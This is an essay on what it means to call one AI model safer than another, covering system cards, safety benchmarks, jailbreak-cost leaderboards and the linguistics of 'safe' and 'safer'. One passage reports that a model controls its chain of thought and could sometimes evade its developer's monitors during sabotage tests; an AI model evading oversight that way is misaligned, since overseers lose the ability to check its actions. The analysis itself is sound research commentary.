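# Is "Safer" a Measurement? What It Means to Say That One AI Model Is Safer Than Another

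## What is claimed when one model is called safer than another

A comparative safety claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that one AI model is safer than another. Developers make such claims when they release a model, testing organisations make them when they publish rankings, and journalists repeat both. Companies choosing a model and officials writing rules rely on these claims because few of them could run the tests themselves. Some people treat the claims as measurements, like the statement that one car brakes in a shorter distance than another, while others treat them as judgements about which harms matter.

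Two claims from 2026 have the usual form. The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, states that the new model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four leading models and ranked their safeguards "from least to most secure" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

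Neither sentence specifies in what respect one model is safer, for whom, or by what standard. The model could be safer for the person typing, or for strangers whom that person might want to hurt. The documents that contain the two sentences give some answers, but these differ. OpenAI counted the responses that its own safety policies do not disallow. FAR.AI estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past a model's defences, and took a higher cost to mean better protection. A model could improve by one measure and get worse by the other.

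Even within a single document, whether a model counts as safer can depend on the respect in which it is compared. OpenAI also reported that Astra's monitorability had decreased. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to commit certain acts of sabotage. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, a trade-press article, concluded, "Safer does not necessarily mean easier to monitor." One could equally conclude that Astra is less safe in this respect. Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI calls Astra its "safest model to date", a phrase that does not mention the higher-risk scenarios.

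### Models, benchmarks and scorers

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts well what comes next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Many current models can also browse the web, run code or send messages if they have access to the right tools. The text that a user supplies is called a prompt. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks, and the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it declines.

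A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, with a scoring method, for testing how a model handles harmful situations. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, for example, HarmBench has 400 items on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) judges each reply as safe or unsafe. Whatever judges the replies is the scorer, which may also be a panel of people, a simple search for certain phrases, or another AI model following written instructions. The scorer can change while the benchmark keeps its name. The Stanford figures come from direct requests and one classifier, whereas the original HarmBench evaluation wraps the requests in 16 methods of attack and uses a different classifier, so one model can have two HarmBench scores.

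Refusals alone are a poor basis for ranking models, because a model that refused everything would come first, as *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis' announcement of a public safety index, notes. Testers therefore also look for over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. The 450 prompts on the Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page test for this by mixing harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe requests that resemble them, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything or by answering everything. OpenAI's main measure for Astra, the safe completion rate, also passes responses that are not refusals, as long as nothing in them breaks the company's policies.

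Developers publish results like these in a system card, which reports the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, runs to more than 300 pages. It covers help with weapons and hacking, responses to harmful requests, the model's conduct when it works as an agent, and alignment, meaning roughly whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic writes in the summary that the model "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers." It also places the model slightly behind its own Claude Mythos Preview on alignment, and admits to some regressions in how the model responds to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. After release, on 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card.

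### From a score to "safer"

Suppose a tester puts the same 400 harmful requests to two models, A and B, and the scorer marks 12 of A's responses and 40 of B's as unsafe. Write $P_i$ for a prompt, $R_i$ for the model's response to it, and $J(R_i; P_i)$ for the scorer's verdict, 1 for unsafe and 0 for anything else. A model's unsafe rate over $n$ prompts is then

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i),$$

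which comes to 3 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. Getting from there to "A is safer than B" takes more than arithmetic.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary medical trial to distinguish three kinds of claim. After three years, 65 per cent of the patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40 per cent of those on standard care. A descriptive claim is that, among the people in the trial, a larger share survived on the new treatment. An inferential claim is that a larger share of patients in general would survive on it, which uses the observed rates as estimates of rates in a larger population. An evaluative claim is that the new treatment is superior. A doctor who makes this claim has decided that three-year survival is a good enough sign of superiority, whatever the drug's side effects, price and availability.

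The tester takes the same steps to get from the two unsafe rates to the word "safer". The tester first infers, from A's better result on these 400 requests with this scorer, that A would do better across the whole range of requests the 400 are meant to represent. This inference is about $\alpha = \Pr[s(R;P)=1]$, where $P$ is a request drawn at random from that range and $s$ is the verdict an ideal judge would give, which the actual scorer $J$ only approximates. The tester then treats a lower $\alpha$ as what safety means, or at least as a good sign of it.

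Chouldechova and colleagues, writing about jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), set two conditions for such a comparison to be meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition no matter how many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which requires that the scores accurately estimate those quantities.

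OpenAI's card shows how easily both can be put in doubt. The company warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. One test of jailbreak resistance also used prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat OpenAI's past models. Those models did worse than Astra, which OpenAI notes is to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which reduces the worry that Astra had merely learned its attackers' habits. But the prompts were still aimed at Astra's predecessors, so some of the gap between the models may reflect that targeting. OpenAI's main benchmark has a milder form of this problem, because the company built it around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

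A score can also be perfectly accurate and have no bearing on safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply this definition without error, but it would be worthless as a measure of safety. They add that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

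### Three questions

The hibiscus case separates three questions that disputes over AI safety tend to treat as one. The question of meaning is what a speaker asserts by calling A "safer" than B. The speaker might mean that A would do less harm overall, or that A is at least as good as B in every respect and better in one. No test result will settle which is meant. The question of measurement is whether the comparison corresponds to any quantity in the world, and whether existing tests track it. The question of value is whether anyone can settle the comparison from the facts alone, or must also decide which harms count and how heavily.

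Astra raises all of these questions. It handles dangerous requests better but is harder to monitor, so whether "safer" is still the right word for it depends partly on what the word means. The measurement question is whether a safe completion rate on deliberately difficult prompts predicts what will happen with ordinary users, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. The value question is how much lost monitorability a gain in safe responses can make up for. Someone could be certain of the answer to one of these questions without knowing the answers to the others.

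### Three senses of "objective"

Defenders of safety ratings call them objective and critics deny it, but the two sides may not be contradicting each other, because "objective" has several meanings.

A claim may be objective in that it is true whatever anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the standard example of a room's temperature, which is the same even if one person finds the room hot and another finds it cold.

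A claim can also be objective in the sense that it makes no value judgements about what is good, bad or important to people. An example is the claim that electrons carry a negative charge. But someone who calls something a "dangerous technology" is partly predicting what might happen and partly judging the risk. The encyclopedia entry gives the phrase as an example of fact and value entangled in one term.

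People also call a result objective because it came from a public procedure that others can repeat. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, calls this procedural objectivity. Her example is a multiple-choice exam, where everyone who marks it with the same answer key gets the same total. Douglas distinguishes eight senses of "objective" and argues that none reduces to another. She leaves out independence from all human thought because nobody yet has a way to check for it.

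One of these can hold without the other. The exam is procedurally objective, yet somebody chose the questions and the pass mark. Douglas writes that procedural objectivity removes individual judgement but "in no way eliminates values". The values are built into the procedure. A benchmark with fixed prompts and an automatic scorer is similar. Two laboratories that run it on the same model should get much the same figure, but that figure will depend on what the people who wrote the scorer's instructions chose to call unsafe.

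A fact can exist even when there is no procedure for establishing it. For example, the number of people who died last year after following a chatbot's medical advice does not depend on opinion, but nobody has a public method for finding it. Even published tests are only partly repeatable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of test results for each model and hazard. Outsiders can read its scores but cannot rerun the tests, because the company keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

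A purely evaluative claim might also be true whatever anyone thinks. Moral realists hold that torture would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. So a critic who shows that "safer" involves values has not yet shown that it is a matter of taste.

### Measurement or value judgement

People who regard safety comparisons as measurements can argue that "safer" works as "warmer" does, once a tester has fixed what to count. They can cite FAR.AI, which calls for a "shared yardstick" in place of each developer's description of itself. FAR.AI needed only $58 to find an attack that worked on the weakest model in every domain tested. It found no such attack on the two strongest models, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. Those figures are the same whatever one's politics. Hardly anyone disputes that help with a chemical weapon is harmful, so a tester can begin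 there, as Artificial Analysis does, even though people disagree about some other harms. They can add that a tester doesn't have to declare any model safe. The grades in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* indicate risk relative to other available models, within the range of hazards tested, and come with an explicit warning that a good grade does not mean a model is free of risk. A tester can publish the rates with their margins of error and let others decide what to do about them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey recommended much the same division of labour to theoretical scientists in 1956.

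Those who regard the comparisons as value judgements reply that a count of responses has no bearing on safety until somebody decides which outcomes are harms, to whom, how bad each one is, and how much usefulness is worth giving up to avoid it. Testers make these decisions before they run the first prompt, and the score depends on them. Nearly everyone condemns chemical weapons, but this shows that people share a value, not that the judgement is free of values. Uncertainty also calls for value judgements. Richard Rudner, whose 1953 argument Jeffrey was trying to escape, pointed out that evidence never rules out error, so anyone who declares a drug safe has judged whether it would be worse to let some patients die of its side effects or to let others die without it. Jeffrey could tell theorists to stop at probabilities, but a developer has to decide whether to release the model. Two people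 could also agree on every response in the test log and still rank the models in opposite orders without either being wrong about the facts.

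## How "safer" can have a meaning without a fixed line for "safe"

Two people who disagree about what counts as safe may still agree that one thing is safer than another. Seuren (1973), in *The Comparative*, gives the example "Planes are safer now than thirty years ago." A nervous passenger who thinks no plane is safe can accept this sentence, and so can a pilot who thinks planes were safe enough all along. Neither has to decide how safe a plane must be to count as safe. The usual explanation is that "safer" compares planes with other planes, while "safe" compares a plane with a threshold.

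### Degrees and thresholds

Linguists call the standard account degree semantics. On this account an adjective assigns each thing a degree, which is a point on a scale. A scale consists of a set of degrees, a dimension such as height or cost, and an ordering of the degrees from less to more. Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood, in *Positive gradable adjective ascriptions without positive morphemes*, give formulas for "hot" and "hotter" that carry over to "safe" and "safer":

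$$\text{A is safe:}\quad \mu_{\text{safe}}(A) \ge \theta_c$$

$$\text{A is safer than B:}\quad \mu_{\text{safe}}(A) > \mu_{\text{safe}}(B)$$

The measure function $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ takes a thing and returns its degree of safety. The threshold $\theta_c$ has the subscript $c$ for "context" because it can differ from one conversation to another. Only the first formula contains a threshold.

Where the threshold lies often depends on what else people are talking about. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, use the example of NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission. It was cheap for a space mission, so the statement "The mission was expensive" is false in a conversation about space missions but true in one about things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses and mountain bikes. In both conversations, it is true that the mission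 cost more than a mountain bike.

The formulas also show that neither "hotter" nor "hot" implies the other. Cariani and colleagues suppose that a city must reach 100°F to count as hot. If Miami is at 95 and Barcelona at 87, Miami is hotter than Barcelona but isn't hot. If Miami is at 105 and Barcelona at 110, Miami is hot even though Barcelona is hotter.

The two imaginary models from the previous section, A and B, had unsafe rates of 3 and 10 per cent. Suppose for now that safety depends only on the unsafe rate. If a model must stay below 1 per cent to count as safe, neither model is safe. If the limit is 5 per cent, only A is safe, and if it is 20 per cent, both are. A is safer than B in all three cases. So a customer who hears only that A is safer can conclude that A is safe enough if B is, but not that A is safe or that B is unsafe.

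Comparatives like "taller" are also more precise than plain adjectives like "tall". If Bill is six feet tall and John is a quarter of an inch taller, it is hard to say whether John is tall compared to Bill, but he is clearly taller, as Fults (2006) points out in *The Structure of Comparison*. However, any difference, no matter how small, makes a comparative true, so a developer could truthfully call a new model safer than the old one even if no user would ever notice the improvement.

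A comparison makes sense only if both degrees come from the same scale. Kennedy and McNally quote a broadcaster who described a man as being as wide as he is tall, which makes sense because width and height are both lengths, while "as wide as he is punctual" does not. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly ask for conceptual coherence in AI tests. Comparing one model's refusal rate with another model's resistance to sabotage does not show which model is safer.

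Seuren wrote the comparative in another way. For him, A is safer than B if there is some extent to which A is safe and B is not:

$$\exists e\,[\text{safe}(A,e) \wedge \neg\,\text{safe}(B,e)]$$

Here $\exists e$ means "there is an extent $e$ such that", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". If being safe to extent $e$ means having at least that degree of safety, the formula is equivalent to the inequality above. Seuren's version makes an ambiguity in the sentence about planes easier to see. On one reading, each plane is safer now than it was thirty years ago. On the other, there is some extent to which every plane is safe now, but thirty years ago not every plane was safe to that extent.

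The second reading amounts to comparing the least safe plane of each period. One very unsafe plane flying today could make the sentence false, however safe the rest of the fleet was. Seuren offered the two readings as approximations, and many speakers probably have something else in mind, such as the safety of the average flight. A company that calls its models safer than last year's also leaves open whether it means the least safe model, the average, or something else.

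### Building "safer" out of "safe"

Degree semantics treats "safe" as a hidden comparison with a threshold. But English forms "safer" by adding an ending to "safe", which suggests that the plain adjective comes first. Klein (1980) therefore started from the plain adjective and did not use degrees.

Castroviejo, McNally and Sassoon, in *The Semantics of Gradability, Vagueness, and Scale Structure* (2018), explain how this kind of theory works. An adjective sorts a comparison class, meaning a set of similar things under discussion, into those it applies to, those it does not apply to, and possibly some in between. The same man may be tall among jockeys and not tall among basketball players. A is safer than B if there is some comparison class in which A counts as safe and B does not:

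$$\exists C\,[\text{safe}_C(A) \wedge \neg\,\text{safe}_C(B)]$$

$\text{safe}_C(A)$ means that A counts as safe among the members of the comparison class $C$. The most useful class is often the one that contains only A and B. A speaker who calls today's planes safer than older ones is then committed to the claim that a line for "safe" could be drawn between the two, but doesn't have to draw it there in any other conversation. In Klein's theory, as in degree semantics, "safer" therefore needs no fixed threshold.

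The two theories have different weaknesses. Degree semantics usually assumes that "A is safe" contains a silent element that supplies the threshold. Cariani and colleagues report that linguists once hoped to find this element spoken aloud in Mandarin or Arabic, but that later analyses went against both candidates. Klein's theory needs no silent element, but it has trouble explaining why sentences like "The hallway is longer than the carpet is green" are odd. If a comparison only requires a way of drawing the lines for "long" and "green", the sentence should be simply true or false. In degree semantics, it is odd because length and greenness have no common scale. Cariani and colleagues propose a compromise in which the adjective supplies both a threshold for the positive form and a background ordering for the comparative.

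For safety, the choice between the theories matters mainly because their assumptions differ. Degrees on a scale are already ordered, so if A's degree is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. Klein has to add a rule to prevent A from ranking above B in one comparison class and below B in another. Even an adjective that looks consistent can fail to give a consistent order if it depends on several criteria. *Klein (1980): A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, an entry in an online library that formalises linguistic theories, constructs a case in which "clever" produces a circular ordering.

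"Safe" depends on several criteria too. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz (2017), in *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives*, warn that an adjective's having a comparative form does not prove that it has an underlying scale. Anyone who writes $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ for AI models therefore assumes, and still has to argue, that the models' safety comes in degrees that can be put in a single order.

### Is "safe" like "tall" or like "full"?

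Linguists call adjectives like "tall" relative because their threshold depends on the context. With an absolute adjective, the threshold comes from an end of the scale. A glass is full only if it holds as much as it can, which is a maximum standard. A towel is wet if there is any water on it, which is a minimum standard.

Faroldi and Soria Ruiz distinguish absolute adjectives from relative ones by the inferences they allow. If one glass is fuller than another, the second glass is not full. If one towel is wetter than another, the first towel is wet. But if Natalia is taller than Matheus, they may both be tall, or neither may be. This affects the earlier point about models A and B. If "safe" works like "full", then "A is safer than B" does imply that B is not safe, because B falls short of the maximum, but it still does not imply that A is safe.

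There is good evidence that "safe" works like "full". Kennedy and McNally find "completely safe" natural and "completely dangerous" odd, and they take this to mean that the scale has a highest degree of safety but no highest degree of danger. Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, class "safe" with "clean" and "healthy" as a total adjective, one that describes the lack of something, in this case danger. They class "dangerous" with "dirty" and "sick" as a partial adjective, one that describes the presence of something. On their account, the threshold for "safe" is the point where no danger remains. The pattern reverses with "slightly", since "slightly dangerous" is ordinary English but "slightly safe" is strange.

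Other tests give the opposite result. "This plane is safe, but that one is safer" sounds unremarkable, while "This glass is full, but that one is fuller" sounds wrong unless the speaker is being careless. By this test, "safe" is relative. Adding "completely" brings the contradiction back: "This plane is completely safe, but that one is safer." So "completely" seems to mark a real endpoint here, though in other sentences it can just be a stronger way of saying "very".

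One way to reconcile the results is to treat the plain word "safe" as loose talk. People call a theatre empty even when a few people are in it, and Kennedy and McNally suggest that such statements can be strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose. Similarly, a passenger who calls a plane safe may be ignoring a small danger.

Faroldi and Soria Ruiz found a similar conflict with moral adjectives such as "ethical" but explain it differently. They argue that when an adjective depends on several respects, words like "perfectly" may range over those respects instead of picking out the end of a scale. "Perfectly healthy" means healthy in every respect, and "slightly sick" sick in some respect. This fits Sassoon's finding, reported in a chapter of the volume edited by Castroviejo and colleagues, that words like "safe" mostly go with "every respect" and words like "dangerous" with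 "some respect". "Completely safe" might then mean good enough in every respect, which is less than perfect.

"Safe" may have both uses. Kennedy and McNally say that they are classifying interpretations of adjectives, and that one adjective can have more than one kind of standard. A bomb-disposal officer who declares a device safe means that it will not explode. An airline that calls its planes safe cannot mean that none of them could ever crash. AI developers are in much the same position as the airline, since a model with any unsafe responses would fail the officer's standard. By that strict standard, "A is safer than B" implies that B is not perfectly safe, which few developers would deny, but B could still be safe by the airline's standard.

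In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) coded the words and grammar people use with these three nouns and the matching adjectives. They found that "safe", "secure" and "risky" frequently occur in the comparative, and inferred that safety, security and risk are not "absolute, all-or-nothing concepts".

That is a good argument against the view that things are either safe or not, with nothing in between. But linguists use "absolute" in a different sense, and the finding does not make "safe" a relative adjective like "tall". "Straight" is absolute in the linguists' sense, yet one rod can be straighter than another even if only a perfectly straight rod counts as straight. According to Kennedy and McNally, the adjectives that resist comparison are those without degrees, such as "extinct" and "nuclear".

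Boholm and colleagues also found that "safe" and "secure" have so many senses that a single definition would be extremely difficult, and that people rarely use "risk" numerically in everyday language. A tester who calls a model safer may have a rate in mind, but many readers probably do not.

### Whether the order can be a matter of opinion

If "safer" needs no threshold, people can disagree about where "safe" begins and still agree about which model is safer. But the comparison may still not be purely factual. When two people disagree about which of two women is taller, at least one of them is wrong, and they can find out who by measuring. When they disagree about whether the chili is tastier than the soup, perhaps neither is wrong, even though the comparison doesn't depend on a threshold for "tasty". Philosophers and linguists call this faultless disagreement.

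Solt (2018), in *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales*, tested which comparatives people treat as having one right answer and which they treat as matters of opinion. She recruited 91 native English speakers online and divided 35 adjectives among four lists, with some adjectives on more than one. Between 20 and 25 people saw each list. They read short dialogues in which one speaker ranked two things and the other reversed the ranking. In one, the speakers disagreed about whether Tommy's shirt was dirtier than his brother's. For each dialogue, participants chose whether only one speaker could be right or it was a matter of opinion. Every list also included 12 other dialogues, half about plain facts, such as a court's verdict, and half about matters such as moral judgements.

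As Solt had expected, participants treated disputes about "taller" and "tastier" differently. They almost always treated disputes about "tall", "old" and "expensive", which have standard units, as factual. They did the same for "full" and "empty", with no significant difference from the first group (p = 0.21). They almost always treated disputes about "beautiful", "tasty", "good" and "fun" as matters of opinion.

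Unexpectedly, a large group of adjectives fell in between, including "clean", "dirty", "sharp", "smooth" and "straight". Answers for these were mixed, with "straight" and "curved" leaning towards fact and "clean" and "dirty" towards opinion. The adjectives without standard units, those with only one end to their scale, and evaluative ones such as "tasty" each differed significantly from the measured group (p < 0.001 for each). Solt cautions that further research might draw the boundaries between her three groups elsewhere.

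She explains the results by two sources of disagreement. Words like "tasty" depend on a judge, the person whose experience or taste is in question. Words like "dirty" describe physical facts, but leave open how to combine them. She offers a deliberately simple formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\mu_{\text{dirty}}(x) = \frac{\sum_i k_i \cdot \text{amount}_i(x)}{\text{size}(x)}$$

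where $\text{amount}_i(x)$ is the amount of dirt of kind $i$ on the thing $x$, and $k_i$ is the weight that the context gives to that kind of dirt. Take two shirts of the same size. The first has 1 unit of grass stain and nothing else, and the second has 3 units of general dinginess. If both kinds of dirt have a weight of 1, the second shirt is dirtier, by 3 to 1. If grass stains have a weight of 5, the first is dirtier, by 5 to 3. People who agree about every mark on the shirts can therefore still disagree about which is dirtier.

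The formula also explains why such disagreements have limits. A spotless shirt scores zero with any positive weights, so it is cleaner than any shirt with dirt that counts. Solt suggests, but did not directly test, that some of her participants imagined two very different shirts and answered "fact", while others imagined a close case and answered "opinion".

She did not test "safe" either. Solt's earlier slides on the experiment, *Multidimensionality, subjectivity and scales* (2015), list "safe" and "dangerous" among adjectives that behave like the mixed group. If that is right, people should treat some disputes over "safer" as factual and others as matters of opinion. This prediction is plausible, but predictions from Solt's theory are not always correct. By her criteria, "intelligent" seems to combine several respects and should have drawn mixed answers, yet participants treated disputes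 about it as purely a matter of opinion.

Experiments of this kind record how a dispute sounds to people, and people can misjudge it. For example, a majority could be wrong in thinking that there is no fact about which of two shirts is dirtier. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) add that researchers rely heavily on faultless disagreement as a test of subjectivity but have given surprisingly little attention to what it shows. Solt's results are better evidence about what comparatives mean than about whether there are facts that make them true.

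Defenders of safety measurement hope "safer" can work like "warmer", which would require an agreed unit. Solt notes that the freezing and boiling points of water give the temperature scale two fixed points that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A rough way to check how close a word is to being a measurement is to use it with an exact ratio. It makes sense to call one tower 2.05 times as tall as another, but "2.3 times as beautiful" sounds ridiculous. "2.3 times as safe" sounds reasonable for planes once somebody explains that it refers to deaths per mile.

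A laboratory can determine which of two soups is saltier, in one sense, by measuring the salt in each. But texture and fat content also affect how salty food tastes, so the soup with less salt may still taste saltier. Similarly, an agreed benchmark would settle which model is safer by that benchmark, but users might still mean something else by "safer".

Seuren's plane example makes the same point if we add numbers. Suppose that thirty years ago there was one death per million flights and the average flight covered 500 miles. Today there is still one death per million flights, but the average flight covers 1,000 miles. The death rate per mile has halved, while the death rate per flight has not changed. Whether planes are safer now depends on which rate we use to order them, and two people could agree on the arithmetic without settling that. Agreeing on a threshold for "safe" would not help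 them. They can use "safer" without a threshold, but they still need an ordering, which the word itself does not specify.

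## Whether "safer" means "less dangerous" or "not more dangerous"

People restate "A is safer than B" in several ways: "B is less safe than A", "A is less dangerous than B", "A is not more dangerous than B", or "A is not unsafe, and B is". A restatement is equivalent to the original only if it is true in exactly the same cases. Only some of these are. We can test them on the two imaginary models from earlier, A with an unsafe rate of 3 per cent and B with 10 per cent, assuming for now that safety depends only on that rate.

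### "B is less safe than A"

"Less dangerous" is the closest of the four in meaning to "safer". In degree semantics, "A is safer than B" and "A is less dangerous than B" both place A's degree of safety above B's, so neither can be true without the other. If A's unsafe rate is 3 per cent and B's is 10 per cent, both sentences are true.

The two sentences give the same ranking but suggest different things. A developer who calls A safer than B seems to be praising A, while a reviewer who calls B less safe than A seems to be criticizing B. A reader could easily conclude from the first sentence that A is safe and from the second that B is not, although neither sentence gives a threshold for being safe.

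### "A is less dangerous than B"

Restating "safer" in terms of "dangerous" changes the adjective, so the restatement depends on how "safe" and "dangerous" are related. Kennedy (2001), in *Polar Opposition and the Ontology of 'Degrees'*, treats them like "tall" and "short". Carmen is taller than Alice exactly when Alice is shorter than Carmen, and a Volvo is safer than a Fiat exactly when a Fiat is more dangerous than a Volvo. Such comparatives are converses, like "parent of" and "child of", so either can replace the other if the two things being compared swap places.

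The simplest explanation is that both adjectives use the same scale and read it in opposite directions. For any two degrees of height $d_1$ and $d_2$,

$$d_1 >_{\text{tall}} d_2 \iff d_2 >_{\text{short}} d_1$$

Kennedy points out that if Carmen's tallness and shortness were the same point on the scale, as this explanation assumes, "Alice is shorter than Carmen is tall" would be an ordinary way to say that Alice is shorter than Carmen. But it is odd, and so is "A Volvo is safer than a Fiat is dangerous". Kennedy instead treats degrees as stretches of the scale. If Alice is 160 centimetres tall and Carmen is 170, Alice's tallness runs from zero to 160 and her shortness from 160 upwards, while Carmen's tallness runs from zero to 170 and her shortness from 170 upwards. Carmen's tallness contains Alice's, and Alice's shortness contains Carmen's, so "Carmen is taller than Alice" and "Alice is shorter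 than Carmen" still imply each other. But no stretch of tallness contains a stretch of shortness, or the other way round, so Alice's shortness and Carmen's tallness can't be ordered.

Not all opposites behave like this. "My watch is faster than your watch is slow" is good English because the two adjectives describe how far each watch is from the right time, in opposite directions. If "safe" and "dangerous" worked like that, with safety on one side of a neutral point and danger on the other, the sentence about the Volvo and the Fiat should sound fine. It sounds odd, which is evidence that the two words share one scale. The evidence is modest, because it rests on one linguist's judgement about one sentence, and because a sentence that mixes opposites can make sense if it is read as comparing how far each thing exceeds its own standard. Kennedy found a newspaper example about whether one baseball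 team was "any more legitimate than the Orioles are fraudulent".

A shared scale does not make every statement about danger translatable into one about safety. Sassoon (2010), in *The degree functions of negative adjectives*, starts from an ostrich 60 inches tall and a chicken 30 inches tall. The ostrich is 30 inches taller, and the chicken is 30 inches shorter. The ostrich is also twice as tall, but it is awkward to call the chicken twice as short. Sassoon's explanation is that "short" reverses the scale of height and also shifts it by an amount that nobody has fixed:

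$$f_{\text{short}}(x) = T - f_{\text{tall}}(x)$$

The unknown $T$ cancels out when we subtract one degree of shortness from another, but not when we divide them, so we can calculate their difference but not their ratio.

The same thing happens if a tester makes a safety score by subtracting the rate of unsafe responses from a fixed number $T$. A's unsafe rate is 3 per cent and B's is 10 per cent, or 3.3 times as high. If $T$ is 100 per cent, A scores 97 and B scores 90, which makes A only 1.08 times as safe. If $T$ is 20 per cent, the scores are 17 and 10, and A is 1.7 times as safe. A leads by 7 points in both cases. A headline that calls A "three times as safe" is therefore best understood as a statement about B's danger. A headline based on the share of safe responses could describe the same results as an 8 per cent improvement.

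"Safer" does not always mean "less dangerous." "The children are safer indoors" does not mean that the children are less dangerous indoors, because "safe" can describe whoever needs protecting as well as whatever might do the harm. People who call a model safer normally use the word in the second sense, in which it does mean "less dangerous."

The comparison is harder when safety has several respects. As reported in the previous section, people tend to call something healthy only if it is healthy in every respect, and sick if it is sick in some respect. If the comparatives followed the same pattern, A would be safer than B only if it were at least as good in every respect and better in one, but it would be more dangerous than B if it were worse in any respect. If B were worse at refusing to help hackers and A were worse at talking to people in distress, each would be more dangerous than the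 other, and neither would be safer. Whether people use the comparatives this way is an open question, but anyone who wants "safer" and "less dangerous" to be interchangeable has to combine the respects in the same way for both.

### Where "less" and the opposite adjective come apart

Even in one respect and on one scale, "less dangerous" and "safer" can differ in meaning when a model is compared with what a rule allows instead of with another model. *When Less is More (And When It Isn't)* (Büring 2007) compares "less loud" with "softer". In a plain comparison they are equivalent, so if Phil played less loud than David, he played softer than David. But suppose the rules let Phil play at 50 to 80 decibels. At 60 decibels he is playing less loud than he is allowed to, because he could go up to 80, but in the natural sense of the words, he is playing softer than he is allowed to only if he drops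 below 50.

The reason is that "softer" contains a hidden negation, roughly "not as loud", and so does the comparative. In "softer than David" the two negations cancel. In "softer than he is allowed to play" they don't, because "allowed" comes between them, and "it is not permitted that he not play this loud" does not mean "it is permitted that he play this loud".

"Safer" and "less dangerous" are not interchangeable when combined with "allowed to" or "has to", which are common in safety rules. If a regulator caps a model's unsafe rate at 5 per cent and A's rate is 3 per cent, A is less dangerous than it is allowed to be. Calling A safer than it is allowed to be would suggest that the rule limits how safe a model can be. The reverse happens with "has to". A model that is safer than it has to be exceeds the requirement, but "less dangerous than it has to be" would suggest that some level of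 danger is required, as it might be for a guard dog.

Büring adds that each phrase can also take the other's meaning, though people find that reading harder to get. Real examples include a headline reporting that industry "emitted less than allowed in 2005", where the limit was a maximum, and a legal submission that a sentence was "less than allowed by law", where the limit was a minimum fine. Similarly, if a model is described as "safer than required" or "less risky than permitted", readers need to know whether the rule sets a minimum or a maximum, and what it limits.

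### "A is not more dangerous than B"

If A is safer than B, then A is not more dangerous than B, at least when the two adjectives share a scale. The inference doesn't run the other way, because the two models may be tied. If both have an unsafe rate of 3 per cent, neither is more dangerous and neither is safer. In symbols,

$$\neg\,[\mu_{\text{danger}}(A) > \mu_{\text{danger}}(B)] \iff \mu_{\text{danger}}(A) \le \mu_{\text{danger}}(B)$$

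and the right-hand side includes the case where the two are equal. The restatement looks better than it is because exact ties are rare when a tester measures finely. Anyone who already knows that A and B have different rates can go from "not more dangerous" to "safer" without going wrong.

A speaker often needs to claim only that a model is "not more dangerous." A company replacing an old model with a more useful one, for example, might reasonably want to show only that the change doesn't increase the danger. It doesn't need to claim that the new model is safer, and readers should not report that it did.

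The formula also assumes that every pair of models can be ranked. Some pairs may have no ranking, because each model is worse in a different respect and nothing settles how to weigh those respects against each other. For such a pair, "A is not more dangerous than B" and "B is not more dangerous than A" are both true, but it doesn't follow that the models are equally dangerous, or that A is at least as safe as B. So "A is not more dangerous than B" is true if A is safer, if the two are equally dangerous, or if they can't be ranked.

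A tester may also write "A is not more dangerous" when the evidence supports only "we did not find that A is more dangerous". Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts on each of two models and gets 6 unsafe responses from the new one and 3 from the old one. A gap that size would often arise by chance even if both models had the same underlying rate, so the tester can truthfully report no statistically significant increase. But the results are just as compatible with the new model being twice as dangerous. To support "not more dangerous", the tester would have to run enough prompts to rule out any increase large enough to matter.

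### "A is not unsafe, and B is"

The last restatement replaces the comparison with a threshold. This has some merit, because if a single line separates unsafe models from the rest, and only B is on the unsafe side, then A must be safer than B. Klein's theory comes close to defining "safer" this way, but it requires only that somebody could draw such a line, whereas the restatement implies that the line actually exists.

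So it fails whenever both models are on the same side of the limit, as A and B are if the limit is 1 or 20 per cent.

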